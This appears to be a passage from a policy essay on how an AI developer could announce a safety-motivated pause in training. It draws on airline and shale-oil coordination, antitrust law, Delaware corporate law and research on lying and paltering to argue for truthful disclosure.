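For restraint to spread in this way, five things have to happen:

1. Investors believe that the first developer is saving money, and reward it.
2. They decide that the other developers should do the same, and press them to.
3. The managers of those developers give in.
4. The managers cut back on training or releasing frontier models, and not on something else.
5. They keep holding back until someone has fixed the safety problem.

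If each step had a 70% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The 70% is made up, but some of the steps look less likely than that.

The first is doubtful for a six-week pause, which saves very little. The second depends on what else the shareholders own. A fund with shares in most of the large AI companies would gain if they all spent less on competing with each other. Someone with shares only in the rival might prefer that the rival take the first developer's customers. Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' promises to slow down had unsettled startups that use their models, which suggests that some customers would consider switching.

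Many managers could also refuse. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, so they can resist pressure from other shareholders. OpenAI has no public shareholders, and neither does a state-backed Chinese developer, which may answer to officials who want it to catch up with the United States. Private investors can press a company, but they can't easily sell their shares after a disappointing quarter, and many invested to fund a race. Sitting out is risky in this market. In March, Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said that every week one lab's model was "leapfrogging the other in some benchmark", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

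Managers who give in to pressure to spend less have easier things to cut than the next model. They can borrow less, or put off a data centre that would have opened in three years, and still start the next training run on time. Shareholders who understood the costs would probably prefer this to leaving finished machines idle.

The last step is the least likely. Shareholders want restraint while they doubt that spending will pay off, and they want growth again when markets recover or a competitor reports strong sales. That could happen long before anyone has fixed the model. A recovery would also give developers more money for larger training runs, so financial restraint might end when caution was most needed.

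### What airline executives said about capacity

The best evidence on whether companies hold back together after talking about discipline comes from US airlines. *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2021) examines earnings calls by 11 airlines between late 2002 and late 2016. Seven were "legacy" carriers, including American, Delta and United, and four were low-cost airlines. The economists looked for calls in which executives said they would practise "capacity discipline", meaning they would limit the number of seats they offered. They used software and manual review to catch other phrases with the same meaning. They compared the calls with monthly government data on how many seats each airline offered between each pair of airports.

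When all the legacy carriers on a route had talked about capacity discipline in the preceding quarter, they offered 2.02% fewer seats there on average. That drop is more than half the size of the average capacity change in comparable markets without such talk, which was 3.67%. Fares also tended to be higher after the airlines had talked about discipline.

Executives may simply have been telling shareholders about cuts they had already planned, perhaps because they expected fewer passengers. If so, an airline that talked about discipline should have offered fewer seats whatever its competitors said. Aryal and colleagues found no reduction in three situations where this explanation predicts one:

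- when a legacy carrier talked about discipline alone
- when a carrier that talked about it had the route to itself
- when all but one of the legacy carriers on the route had talked about it

A legacy carrier that had not talked about discipline did not cut its seats, even when all its legacy competitors on the route had talked about it. This is evidence against another explanation, that the airlines were honestly sharing what they knew about demand and each then cut seats for its own reasons. If that explanation were right, an airline should have responded to bad news from its competitors even if it had said nothing itself.

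These results are discouraging for a developer that hopes to start a trend alone. An airline's talk had no measurable effect unless every other legacy carrier on the route joined in, and at least one frontier developer is a private company that holds no public earnings calls. The effect was also small, at 2%, which is roughly comparable to one week in a year. That percentage does not transfer directly to AI, because an airline can adjust its seats route by route and month by month, while a training run either starts or doesn't.

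The study also offers little evidence that shareholders spread the restraint. A research assistant looked for occasions when institutional investors were the first to mention capacity discipline, and found only three. Investors may have pressed airlines in private, but the pattern fits coordination between the airlines better. The economists could not tell whether one airline led and the others followed, because they had only quarterly data on the calls. They also did not show that the airlines had an explicit agreement, let alone a legally binding one.

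By the time of the study, the airlines were already in legal trouble. In July 2015 the Washington Post reported that the Justice Department was investigating American, Delta, Southwest and United for possible collusion. The department had demanded their communications about capacity with each other, Wall Street analysts and major shareholders. Passengers sued, and American and Southwest settled. In 2023 a federal judge refused to rule for Delta and United without a trial.

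### Capital discipline in the shale oil industry

Output from a shale well falls quickly, so a shale company has to keep drilling to maintain production. In the 2010s many US producers borrowed heavily to grow, and lost their shareholders a lot of money. After oil prices collapsed in 2020, the listed producers promised capital discipline. They drilled less than they could have, and paid out more of their cash in dividends and share buybacks. Many continued to hold back when oil passed $100 a barrel in 2022. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas survey that March, 59% of oil and gas executives said investor pressure for capital discipline was the main reason.

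This is the closest parallel to the hoped-for effect in AI, because shareholders seem to have pressed a whole group of competitors to hold back. It also shows a weakness of the idea, since privately owned producers, which had no such shareholders, expanded faster during the recovery.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, suspected that shareholder pressure was not the whole explanation. In October 2023 Exxon agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, the largest oil producer in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, for $64.5 billion. The FTC issued a complaint in May 2024. According to the agency's later *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the complaint alleged that Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, had used public and private communications "to organize tacit (and potentially express) coordination of capital investment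 discipline" and oil production. It also alleged that he had discussed production with officials from OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries.

The FTC let the merger go ahead on the condition that Exxon keep Sheffield off its board, and finalized the order in January 2025. The order also barred Exxon from appointing most other Pioneer employees or directors to its board for five years, according to the FTC. The FTC did not sue Sheffield, who denied colluding with OPEC and went to court to have the order overturned.

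In July 2025 the FTC, which by then had a Republican majority, set the order aside. It wrote that no court would have found the merger unlawful, because the two companies' combined share of the world oil market was in the low single digits. Holyoak (2025), a commissioner who had voted against the original order, had objected that the order targeted someone who was not a party to it. The FTC also lifted a similar ban on John Hess, head of the oil company Hess (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Tosses Orders Against Exxon, Chevron Board Appointments*, 2025). Morenne and Michaels (2025) reported in *Oil CEOs Get Their Revenge on Biden's Antitrust Enforcers* that by then Sheffield no longer wanted the seat.

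The reversal did not clear Sheffield of the allegations. The FTC wrote that it took the alleged conduct seriously, and that some communications with OPEC countries might break antitrust law. It objected that the earlier commissioners had used a merger review to deal with one man's statements. It also pointed out that the complaint never accused him of unlawful collusion or of inviting others to collude.

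Private lawsuits against companies in the same industry began before the FTC's complaint. In January 2024, fuel buyers filed the first of several class actions, accusing Pioneer and seven other shale producers of conspiring to limit production and raise prices. The companies deny it. A panel of judges later sent the cases to a single court in New Mexico. The cases do not depend on the FTC's order.

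If each producer was obeying its shareholders, the restraint spread lawfully, but if executives were also signalling to each other, some of it may have been unlawful. It is hard to tell from the outside which explanation is right, because in both cases an observer would see competitors cutting back and using the same phrase.

### When a public statement becomes an offer

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can watch each other and independently make the same decision without breaking it. But courts can infer an agreement from public statements and later behaviour, especially if each company's behaviour made sense only if its competitors did the same. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and executives who take part in a cartel can go to prison for up to 10 years.

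The FTC can treat an offer to collude as an unfair method of competition even if nobody accepts it and there is no agreement. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of two US publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, used an earnings call to announce higher prices. He said the company would go back to cutting prices if its competitor kept pursuing its customers. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006.

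Aryal and colleagues quote an airline executive who similarly said that the industry needed "a proportionate reduction in capacity across all carriers". The airline would first make some cuts of its own, see what competitors did, and reverse the cuts if it lost ground.

The wording of an AI developer's statement would matter in the same way. These examples are invented, and the assessments cover only antitrust law:

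| Statement to investors | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| "We postponed our training run to control spending." | Low, because the company is describing its own decision |
| "The whole industry is spending too much on training." | Low by itself, but useful to plaintiffs if competitors then cut back together |
| "We will hold back for as long as our competitors do." | High, because this is a conditional offer |

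The third statement would also be risky if the company gave a safety reason. Anthropic's June statement about slowing down if its rivals verifiably did came fairly close to it. A company discussing public policy probably faces less antitrust risk than one discussing prices with its only competitor, but Anthropic's statement still made slowing down conditional on its rivals doing the same.

### Why a financial reason may look more like a cartel

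Cartels restrict supply to increase their profits. A developer that says it is holding back to improve returns therefore gives the same motive a cartel would have. A developer that cites an alarming evaluation has a reason to stop regardless of what its competitors do, which makes it easier to believe that it decided alone.

A false financial reason would be especially awkward in an antitrust case. Plaintiffs would point out that the hypothetical company's pause saved far too little for cost to explain it, and argue that the company had made up the reason to hide an agreement. Courts count a false explanation as evidence of conspiracy. The company's best defence would be the evaluation, but producing it would prove to shareholders that the company had misled them. Any message saying the financial reason was meant to help rivals slow down would also help the antitrust plaintiffs.

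A safety reason is much less useful to companies that did make an agreement. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that the society could not justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

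### The case for talking openly to shareholders

The opposing view is that executives who tell shareholders about their spending plans are doing what financial regulation encourages. Aryal and colleagues describe a conflict between this regulation, which promotes openness with investors, and antitrust law, which discourages competitors from sharing their strategies. The SEC restricts selective disclosure, so a US chief executive generally can't tell a few analysts about a spending cut without also making it public, where competitors can see it.

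In October 2008, the head of AirTran, a low-cost airline, told analysts that it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but preferred to follow Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta. Delta announced a fee within weeks, and AirTran followed. Passengers sued, alleging collusion, but the courts ruled for the airlines because the evidence was consistent with each having decided independently.

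This view seems right about ordinary statements. A developer that truthfully says it postponed a run to save money should have little to fear. The FTC's order in the Exxon case also suggests that the agency's current leaders would be reluctant to bring a case over talk of discipline alone. However, private plaintiffs can sue without the FTC's approval, and later commissioners may disagree with the current ones. AI developers also could not rely on one argument that helped in the Exxon case, that the market has too many competitors for one executive to coordinate. Baasch counted at least five frontier labs and did not think concentration was a problem, but five companies can coordinate much more easily than the world's oil producers.

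### Open coordination on safety in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei distinguished between what Anthropic could do alone, such as letting in outside evaluators, and what the industry would have to do together, such as setting common safety standards and limiting the rate of unchecked AI progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* that US competition specialists also worried that a collective slowdown could be an illegal agreement.

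AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google almost immediately. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, they accused the companies of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". AP described possible harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs may find this harm hard to prove, because they would have to show what better models they would otherwise have had, and when. Agreeing in public that the industry should slow down also may not amount to a promise to do so. But the case shows that stating a safety reason openly does not protect developers from being sued.

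Developers that coordinate openly can first ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would currently challenge a proposed arrangement. A developer that had told investors it was pausing for financial reasons could hardly request such a letter for a joint safety pause.

AI developers asked for legal protection in 2026 and met considerable suspicion. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies then asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump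 administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". There is no sign that any exemption had become law by early December.

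The government accord signed in September does not fill this gap. President Trump and six AI companies agreed on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so it cannot suspend the antitrust laws. It also does little to encourage companies to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

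In November, antitrust experts were still debating whether competitors that agree to slow down for safety need special protection. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of them. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, and some suggested business review letters or FTC advisory opinions. One warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might prevent the antitrust agencies from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. The agencies had withdrawn their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, which left companies with less guidance.

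A law requiring every frontier developer to slow down would avoid most of these problems, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other. Amodei proposed legislation like this in November, including speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Such a law would bind private developers as well as listed ones and would not lapse when the stock market recovered, but Congress could not impose it on developers in China.

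## Whether a leader needs a financial reason, and what can truthfully be said

Unless a law makes every developer slow down, a leader who pauses for safety has to answer to shareholders. Much of the appeal of a financial reason comes from the belief, mostly wrong in the United States, that a listed company may not put anything ahead of profit. Shareholders can sell their shares or vote against the directors, but they would almost certainly lose a lawsuit over a six-week safety pause.

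### The Chicago Cubs and their lights

The business judgment rule is the presumption by which courts leave informed, good-faith decisions to directors who have no conflict of interest. The 1968 Illinois case *Shlensky v. Wrigley* shows how broad it is. Every major league baseball team except the Chicago Cubs had installed lights for evening games, which more people could attend. Philip Wrigley, who owned about 80% of the Cubs, refused. A minority shareholder sued, alleging that Wrigley had admitted he was not interested in whether lights would make money. Wrigley thought baseball was a "daytime sport" and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The shareholder pointed out that the Cubs drew smaller weekday crowds than the White Sox, who played at night in the same city, although the two teams' weekend crowds were similar.

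The shareholder lost without a trial. The court suggested that a run-down neighbourhood might eventually keep fans away or reduce the value of the ballpark. It did not ask whether Wrigley had thought of this, or whether either outcome was likely. The judges considered the decision the directors' business as long as it involved no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest.

A chief executive who postpones a training run because of an alarming evaluation has a much clearer business reason than Wrigley did, since a dangerous model could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Fear for humanity is not a conflict of interest. Einer Elhauge (2005), in *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest*, notes that the law generally counts only financial interests as conflicts. A committee of the American Bar Association gave the example of a director who may vote on a deal that benefits a religious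 institution he is deeply devoted to.

The rule requires an informed decision, so the directors should see the evaluation. A chief executive who withholds it to protect the claim that the pause was made for budget reasons weakens the legal protection for the pause.

### Ford's dividends and craigslist's culture

Lawyers who believe in a duty to maximise profit usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a Michigan case from 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends so that the company could expand, employ more people and cut the price of its cars. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10% of the shares, sued. The court wrote that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and it ordered the company to pay them more money. The court had no doubt that philanthropic feelings had influenced Ford, but it refused to stop the expansion because "judges are not business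 experts".

The court overruled Ford only on the cash that the company did not need for the expansion. Elhauge suspects that Ford was withholding it to depress the share price and buy out the Dodges cheaply, which would have been an ordinary conflict of interest. Postponing a training run is more like the expansion, which the court left alone.

The craigslist case, *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), is harder to explain away. eBay owned a minority stake in craigslist, the classified advertising site, and had started a competing site. Craigslist's controlling shareholders, Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, adopted a plan that would have diluted eBay's stake if it bought more shares. They said they wanted to protect craigslist's culture of public service, which included running most ads for free. Delaware's Court of Chancery, the most important US court for company law, struck down the plan. It held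 that directors of a for-profit company with outside shareholders could not defend a policy that openly aimed not to maximise the company's economic value.

The court objected to a measure that two controlling shareholders had aimed at a third shareholder, but it did not order craigslist to charge for its advertisements. Judges examine such measures more closely than everyday business decisions. A safety pause, by contrast, treats all shareholders alike. Still, the case shows the risk of announcing that profit does not matter. Wrigley allegedly said much the same and won, but a chief executive would be unwise to count on that result in Delaware.

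### Invoking the appropriate words

Elhauge argues that managers have always had some freedom to sacrifice profit in the public interest. To enforce a duty to maximise profit, judges would have to decide which business plans would make the most money, which they cannot do reliably. So they accept almost any link to long-term profit, and managers can in practice choose the less profitable course. He also thinks the law sometimes grants this freedom openly. When he was writing, no state required companies to maximise profit, every state allowed them to make unprofitable donations, and thirty had laws letting managers consider groups such as employees and local communities. Delaware had no such law, but its courts had let directors consider these groups when resisting a takeover. But when control of a company is being sold, directors must seek the best price.

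One objection is that managers have this freedom only while they claim a business purpose. Donohue writes in *Comment on Elhauge* that a well-advised manager can protect virtually any decision "by invoking the appropriate words". Elhauge considers a timber company whose managers decline to cut down whole forests, then admit "in an incautious moment" that this will never pay. He believes they may still decline. Many Delaware judges would disagree. An opinion in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* quotes the principle that groups other than shareholders "may be considered only instrumentally". Leo Strine headed the Court of Chancery when he published an essay, based on a 2011 lecture, arguing that society endangers the public interest by not being clear-eyed about the role of for-profit corporations.

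The objection seems right that Delaware courts reward managers who talk about profit, but a company can meet that expectation without a financial cover story. A chief executive who has just seen an alarming evaluation can sincerely say, "We believe that investigating this result is in the company's long-term interest," and the business judgment rule doesn't require more than that.

The disagreement would matter more if a company permanently stopped frontier development and admitted that shareholders would never benefit. Even Elhauge reads *Dodge* as requiring that public purposes remain incidental to making money. An ordinary company that gave up its main business for the good of humanity would test that limit.

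### Public benefit corporations and founders' votes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests, its public purpose, and the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. They can therefore pause to protect outsiders without arguing that shareholders will eventually gain. If their decision about how to balance these interests is informed and disinterested, Delaware's statute protects it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

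Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, and at a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The legal form therefore allows a company to pause for safety but gives outsiders no way to require it.

Most chief executives are more likely to lose their job than to lose a lawsuit, but Anthropic's founders are unusually secure. A company they own holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders who disliked a pause could not vote out the leadership, and a hostile bidder could not simply buy control.

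This control protects whatever the founders decide, whether cautious or reckless. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the trust might not be able to insist on a pause that they opposed. Wrigley, by contrast, owned about 80% of the Cubs and so bore about 80% of the cost of playing in daylight. The founders' special share adds to their votes but not to their share of the cost of a pause, because it carries no economic rights.

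### Shareholders who never trade

A leader who is free to pause still may not lie about it. Delaware directors owe shareholders honesty even when they are not asking them to vote, as the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Malone v. Brincat* (1998). Shareholders of Mercury Finance, a car-loan company, alleged that its directors had overstated its earnings for years, reporting $120.7 million for 1996 when the true figure was $56.7 million. They said the company had lost about $2 billion in value as a result. A lower court had ruled that investors harmed by false information in the market must rely on federal law. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that directors breach their duty if they knowingly spread false information that injures the company or an individual shareholder.

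This could help the long-term investor who has no federal claim, but they would still have to show that the lie, not the danger itself, caused a loss. It would be easier to argue that the lie harmed the company through fines, legal costs and lost business. A shareholder could then sue the directors on the company's behalf. The judges in *Malone* declined to create a state version of the federal rule that presumes investors relied on the market price, and large class actions are harder without that presumption. They also upheld the dismissal of the Mercury complaint as drafted, but let the shareholders amend it.

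Directors who misjudge the danger and pause unnecessarily face little legal risk. According to Elhauge, well over 90% of Delaware corporations had adopted charter provisions that free managers from liability to the company for illegal acts that are not "knowing". A chief executive who invents a reason for the pause knows it is false, so the law does not protect that statement at all, though it would have protected the decision itself very well.

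### Five truthful announcements

The hypothetical company has several honest ways to announce its pause. Each of these takes two sentences:

| Approach | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Both reasons, in order of weight | "We have postponed our next training run by six weeks because an internal evaluation raised a serious safety concern. The cost of the run was a lesser consideration, and we would not have postponed it for that reason alone." |
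| Safety as a financial risk | "An internal evaluation found dangerous behaviour that could harm people and expose us to lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. We have postponed our next training run by six weeks to investigate it." |
| A policy disclosed in advance | "We have postponed our next training run by six weeks under the pause policy we published in March. That policy requires a delay when an evaluation crosses its danger threshold." |
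| A bare announcement | "Our next training run will start about six weeks later than planned. We do not comment on the reasons for changes to our training schedule." |
| The reason without the technical details | "We have postponed our next training run by six weeks because an internal evaluation found a serious safety problem. We are withholding technical details that could help someone misuse our existing models." |

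The first wording is honest only if cost really played a part in the decision.

A company needs a pause policy before a worrying safety result appears. If it has published one, investors bought their shares knowing that such a delay could happen, and the chief executive can cite a rule instead of defending a personal judgement. The policy must be specific. If it allows delays "for safety, financial or technical reasons", the company can truthfully cite it every time without revealing the actual reason. A clear policy also makes it awkward not to pause when a result crosses the threshold, which may be why some developers have weakened theirs.

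The bare announcement protects the most information and usually carries little legal risk, but its second sentence has to describe a real practice. A company that blames its other delays on late chip deliveries cannot truthfully claim that it never comments on delays. The announcement also does not warn rivals.

In the hypothetical case, the best choice seems to be to give the reason and withhold the details. Investors learn why the run is late, other developers learn that someone has had a serious alarm, and attackers learn very little. The company must have a real security reason for whatever it withholds. If it needs a few days to check whether the result is real, it could announce the pause first and give the reason later, if disclosure rules allow the wait.

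### When safety really is a financial risk

Leaders may be tempted to describe safety as a financial risk because the description is true and uses terms familiar to shareholders. Anthropic's prospectus often does this. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports its warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The company also told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or forgo purchases.

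Two questions help separate an accurate description from an evasive one. Would the company have paused if it had cared only about its own expected losses? And would a listener understand that the model itself may be dangerous?

An example shows how the answer to the first question can change. In the earlier illustration, a six-week pause costs the company about $92 million after electricity savings. Suppose the pause would eliminate a 1% chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage to other people.

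- If lawsuits and lost sales would cost the company $20 billion, its own expected loss is 1% × $20 billion = $200 million. The pause is worthwhile on financial grounds alone.
- If the company would lose only $5 billion, its expected loss is $50 million, which is less than the cost of the pause. A company that pauses anyway is doing so for the sake of other people.

In both cases the expected damage to others is $1 billion. The company could truthfully give its financial risk as a sufficient reason in the first case but not in the second. Even in the first, "we paused to manage legal and commercial risk" would be evasive, because most listeners would imagine a copyright dispute. The wording in the table avoids this by putting dangerous behaviour and harm to people before lawsuits.

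A financial reason explains a pause less well as the danger grows. Shareholders of a $500 billion company cannot lose more than $500 billion on their shares, however many people an accident kills. Liability can explain well why a company fixed a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it explains poorly why someone stopped a model that might escape human control.

### Is a well-meant lie justified?

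Suppose the chief executive accepts all this but still prefers statement A, the claim that the company postponed "only to keep spending in line with returns". The moral argument for it is that a false sentence on an earnings call does little harm, while an uncontrolled model or a market panic could do enormous harm. Most people think it right to lie to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding, so they accept that preventing a great harm can justify a lie.

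But the pause itself prevents the harm from the model, and the company can pause without lying. Statement A should therefore be compared with a truthful announcement of the same pause. A has to achieve something extra, such as avoiding a panic that even a bare announcement would have caused. The deception also does harm. In the earlier worked example, people who bought shares after the false statement overpaid by as much as $8 each.

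The argument is stronger if a truthful announcement would end the pause. Suppose a board would overrule its chief executive on safety but not on the budget. The lie would then protect the pause, but because nobody had told the directors about the danger, they could restart the run as soon as the finances improved. The philosopher Sissela Bok proposed in *Lying* (1978) that anyone considering a lie should first look for a truthful alternative, and then ask whether reasonable people would accept the justification if they heard it. Statement A probably fails at the first step.

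According to the argument from trust, the developer will eventually want to tell the public that it has fixed the problem and that the model is safe to release. People will have less reason to believe this if they know the developer once invented a reason for a safety decision. Other developers could lose trust too, since outsiders would start to wonder whether their ordinary delays had undisclosed causes.

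In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made a broader case against strategic dishonesty among people who worry about AI. They had met researchers, investors and politicians who thought that stopping the development of highly capable AI would be good but was infeasible, and that calling for it would make them look extreme. These people concluded that it was better to support modest measures and be "tactical" about their real beliefs, while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour considered this lying too, arguing that it misleads everyone else about what should be done and about what people concerned with AI safety believe.

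Many readers thought the essay had gone too far. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher whom the essay accused of hiding his beliefs, replied that he had never hidden his views about the dangers of AI or the advantages of going slower. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, objected that many of the people criticised probably did not hold the beliefs attributed to them. Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, doubted that most people would call this kind of reticence lying. A participant in the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who conceal their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but said that accusing them of lying and cowardice felt "off".

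The critics are right that silence and lying are different, and a company may have good reasons to keep an evaluation private. But their objections do not justify statement A, which is a lie by anyone's definition. The point about making honesty harder also applies to developers. If three companies blame their safety pauses on budgets, a fourth that mentions danger will look like the only one with a dangerous model.

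Alfour later argued that candour also works better. *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) credits a campaign that briefed British lawmakers directly about extinction risk with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. A reply to *The Spectre* objected that briefings and signatures prove little unless the lawmakers make the issue a priority. That objection seems fair, and a campaign group, unlike a company, has no share price to protect. The evidence that honesty works better is weaker than the argument that a company has a duty to be honest.

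### How people judge misleading truths

Statement B ("The postponement will lower spending this quarter") is true, but it is an example of what psychologists call paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) compared paltering with lying in a series of experiments, mostly about negotiations.

People find paltering easier than lying. In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, while 21% admitted telling outright lies that often. In an online experiment, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start, to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could choose between the truth and a lie ("This car has never had problems"), and 55% chose the lie. Others could choose between the truth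 and a palter, that the car had started without trouble in freezing weather the week before. Of these, 71% chose the palter, even though it gave them only a 60% chance of a $1 bonus, compared with 80% for the lie.

A face-to-face experiment tested how people react to being deceived. Eighty students each played the seller of a piece of land, which was worth far more if the buyer planned to develop it commercially. The buyers worked for the researchers, and all of them had such plans. When the sellers asked, some buyers admitted it, some lied, and some said truthfully that they had only ever developed residential property. The sellers then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, learned the truth, and rated the buyer's honesty from 1 to 7.

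| What the buyer did | Lowest price the seller would accept, on average | Honesty rating after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|
| Told the truth | $53.6 million | 5.99 |
| Paltered | $46.5 million | 2.98 |
| Lied | $45.2 million | 2.32 |

Paltering worked almost as well as lying, and the sellers resented it almost as much. The difference between the last two honesty ratings was not statistically significant, but with only 80 people in the experiment, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. An online version with 155 people gave a similar result. On a seven-point scale of how unethical the buyer's answer was, participants rated the palter 4.30, the lie 4.61 and the honest answer 3.24.

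The people who paltered judged themselves much more kindly than the people they dealt with did. In 98 online negotiations, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8. In the last experiment, 255 participants imagined selling a car and paltering about its engine. They considered themselves less ethical if the buyer had asked about the engine (2.74) than if they had volunteered the remark (3.41). Rogers and colleagues say the people deceived held this harsher view of prompted palters, but the participants were sellers rating themselves.

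Other researchers later accused Francesca Gino, one of this paper's co-authors, of falsifying data in different papers, which she denies. Her four co-authors recorded who had collected the data for this paper on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* page. Three say she was involved only in the survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. The experiments on how deceived people react therefore do not appear to depend on her data.

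Selling a car is also quite unlike running an AI company. The deceivers in these experiments wanted money for themselves, and some shareholders might forgive a chief executive who misled them to prevent a disaster. But shareholders expect more candour from the people who run their company than a buyer expects from a stranger selling a car. The results at least suggest that a chief executive will underestimate how angry people would be about statement B, especially if it was the answer to an analyst's direct question. Before using statement B, the company could read it to someone who knows nothing about the evaluation and ask why they think the run is late.
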